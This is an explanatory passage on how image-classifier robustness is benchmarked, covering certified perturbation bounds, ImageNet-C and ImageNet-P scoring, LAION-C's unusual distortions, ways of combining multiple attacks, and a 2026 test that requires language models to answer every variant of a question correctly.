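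The certified network came with a proof that it would keep the test set's label on at least 87% of images under any change of this size. It kept the original label for 96% of the 100 automatically made images, but it agreed with people on only 63% of them, and on 12% of the hand-edited ones. The proof is correct, but the changes it covers include some that turn one digit into another. On the automatically made images that people labelled differently from the original, an undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time, and five defended networks between 8% and 27%.

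A limit of 0.4 is about 13 times the 8/255 common on CIFAR-10, so this problem is less likely to affect the usual pixel tests. Tramèr and colleagues also found that training on slightly rotated and shifted digits together with pixel perturbations made networks' labels match people's more often, though the networks trained this way against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network.

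No formula can determine in general which changes preserve an image's label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always ranks same-label images as closer is as hard as the classification task. The practical alternative is to ask people, and Yang and colleagues suggest timing them as they label rotated images and allowing only angles that don't slow them down. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the strongest of ImageNet-C's five severities because the damage often hides the object.

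### Benchmarks of common corruptions

ImageNet-C comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 corruptions, including four kinds of blur and changes in brightness and contrast, at five severities each. Nobody searches for the most harmful setting, so it measures average-case accuracy. Because some corruptions are harder than others, the score compares each network with AlexNet, a network from 2012:

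corruption error = (sum of the network's five error rates) / (sum of AlexNet's five error rates)

If a network's error rates are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% and AlexNet's are 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80%, the network's corruption error is 150/300, or 50%. The main score is the mean corruption error over all 15 corruptions. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, with 57 for brightness, 71 for contrast and between 75 and 89 for the blurs. Its error on clean images was only 55% of AlexNet's, so it improved on AlexNet less for corrupted images than for clean ones.

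ImageNet-P, a companion benchmark to ImageNet-C, includes the rotations and shifts that ImageNet-C lacks. It turns a photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames, for example by sliding it one pixel at a time, and counts how often the predicted label changes from one frame to the next. A network that gives the same wrong answer for every frame gets a perfect score, so the score has to be read alongside accuracy.

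Scores on ImageNet-C have improved greatly. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a score of 19.6 (lower is better) for a large model pretrained without labels. This was the best of nine models, with the runner-up at 22.7 and the model's predecessor, DINOv2, at 24.1. Scores from different papers may not be comparable, because some papers report error relative to AlexNet and others the plain error rate. For example, ResNet-50 scores 76.7 in Hendrycks and Dietterich's table and 58.1 in Mintun and colleagues'.

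### Unforeseen distortions and many attacks at once

Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the test corruptions, but training sets of billions of web images already include blurred, noisy and heavily compressed ones. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces six artificial distortions that rarely occur online. One rebuilds the image as a mosaic of other images, one covers it with stickers, and one changes the brightness in a checkerboard pattern. The others are digital glitches, bent vertical lines and overlaid shapes.

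One study tested 58 image classifiers and 19 people on 16 broad categories of image. A large model that scored 99.8% on clean images scored 88.2% on images distorted with a checkerboard, 45.2% with a mosaic and 24.6% with stickers. After training on the distortions, it scored 97.8%, 80.6% and 67.4% respectively, so the distorted images still contain much of the information needed to classify them. The best models matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions, but people beat every model on images with the strongest vertical-line distortion.

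These distortions are unforeseen, but they aren't chosen to fool a particular model. Two of the six resemble ones that Kaufmann and colleagues used in 2019 to test robustness against unforeseen adversaries. In such an attack, the tester would also search for the most harmful version of the distortion for each image, such as the worst position for a sticker.

A benchmark's result depends on how it combines its attacks as well as on which attacks it includes. In the table of four images, accuracy is 50% against an attacker who can only rotate and 75% against one who can only shift. The average is 62.5%, but accuracy is only 25% against an attacker who can choose either for each image. AutoAttack uses this stricter method, counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four of its attacks. In Sitawarin and colleagues' one-error test, accuracy was 82.0% after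 the first attack, then fell to 78.8%, 78.0% and 77.3% as each of the others was added. The 21.4% that Sehwag and colleagues measured over 24 attacks is an average, so accuracy against an attacker who could choose among the 24 for each image would be at most 21.4% and probably much lower.

### Requiring every answer to be right

Requiring a correct answer every time also lowers the scores of the newest AI models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, more than half of them with images. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants. The researchers made the variants by renaming things in the question, reordering its clauses, or changing the layout or details of the picture, rather than by applying a standard set of rotations, blurs or colour changes. The task and its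 difficulty had to stay the same, but the correct answer could change.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try, with an average of 96.9%. Their average chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly on all four tries was 85.8%. Repetition alone explains little of this drop, since requiring four correct tries at a single question lowered the average only to 95.5%.

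GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right 97.8% of the time on one try. If its errors were spread at random, it would get all 16 answers right in 70% of families, but it did so in 92.4%. Its errors therefore cluster in particular questions, just as an image classifier's errors under random transformations cluster in particular images.

The variants are harder than ordinary rewordings, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one of seven earlier models had failed. But they didn't search for the wording that would fool each model, so an attacker who did could probably push the 86% lower. They also discarded 115 of the 251 families that had passed a test with human volunteers, for faults such as ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers and variants that changed the task.
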